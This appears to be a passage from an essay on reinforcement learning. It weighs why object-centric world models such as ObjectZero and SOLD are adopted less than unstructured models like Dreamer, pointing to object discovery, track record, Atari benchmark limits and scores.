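Poor object discovery is another strong candidate for what blocks adoption. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* calls the difficulty of separating objects in complex, realistic scenes "a major barrier" to using ObjectZero in the real world. Mosbach and colleagues name the same problem for SOLD's encoder. ObjectZero nearly matched EfficientZeroV2, so its developers can't have seen lower scores as the main obstacle. In a cluttered kitchen, the slots may separate objects too poorly for anyone to get as far as comparing scores. But the real-robot results of Chapin and colleagues show that slots can already help in some physical scenes.

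Unstructured models also have a longer record of working. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints (2026)* cites strong evidence for the Dreamer family from agents that act in their environments, including real robots. A team that wants a working agent has good reason to start from a method with that record and widely tested code. Zidan and colleagues write that researchers on latent dynamics, video generation and object-centric representations often work in relative isolation, which would slow the spread of slots even where they help. How much either factor matters is a guess, because neither source measures why people choose a model.

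Common benchmarks also measure little of what object structure does best. According to Delfosse and colleagues, researchers use Atari more than the next eight benchmarks combined. The standard Atari test trains and evaluates an agent on the same game, so it doesn't measure generalization to new objects, and few Atari games depend on finding an odd one out. Scores don't reflect readability either, since the pixel agent that depended on its opponent's paddle still earned a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong.

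Lower scores may also discourage some people, particularly in games such as Breakout, where the property list did so badly. But the published reasons are more often set-up work and object discovery, which would discourage people even if the scores were equal. To find out how much the score matters, researchers would have to ask the people who build these agents which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.
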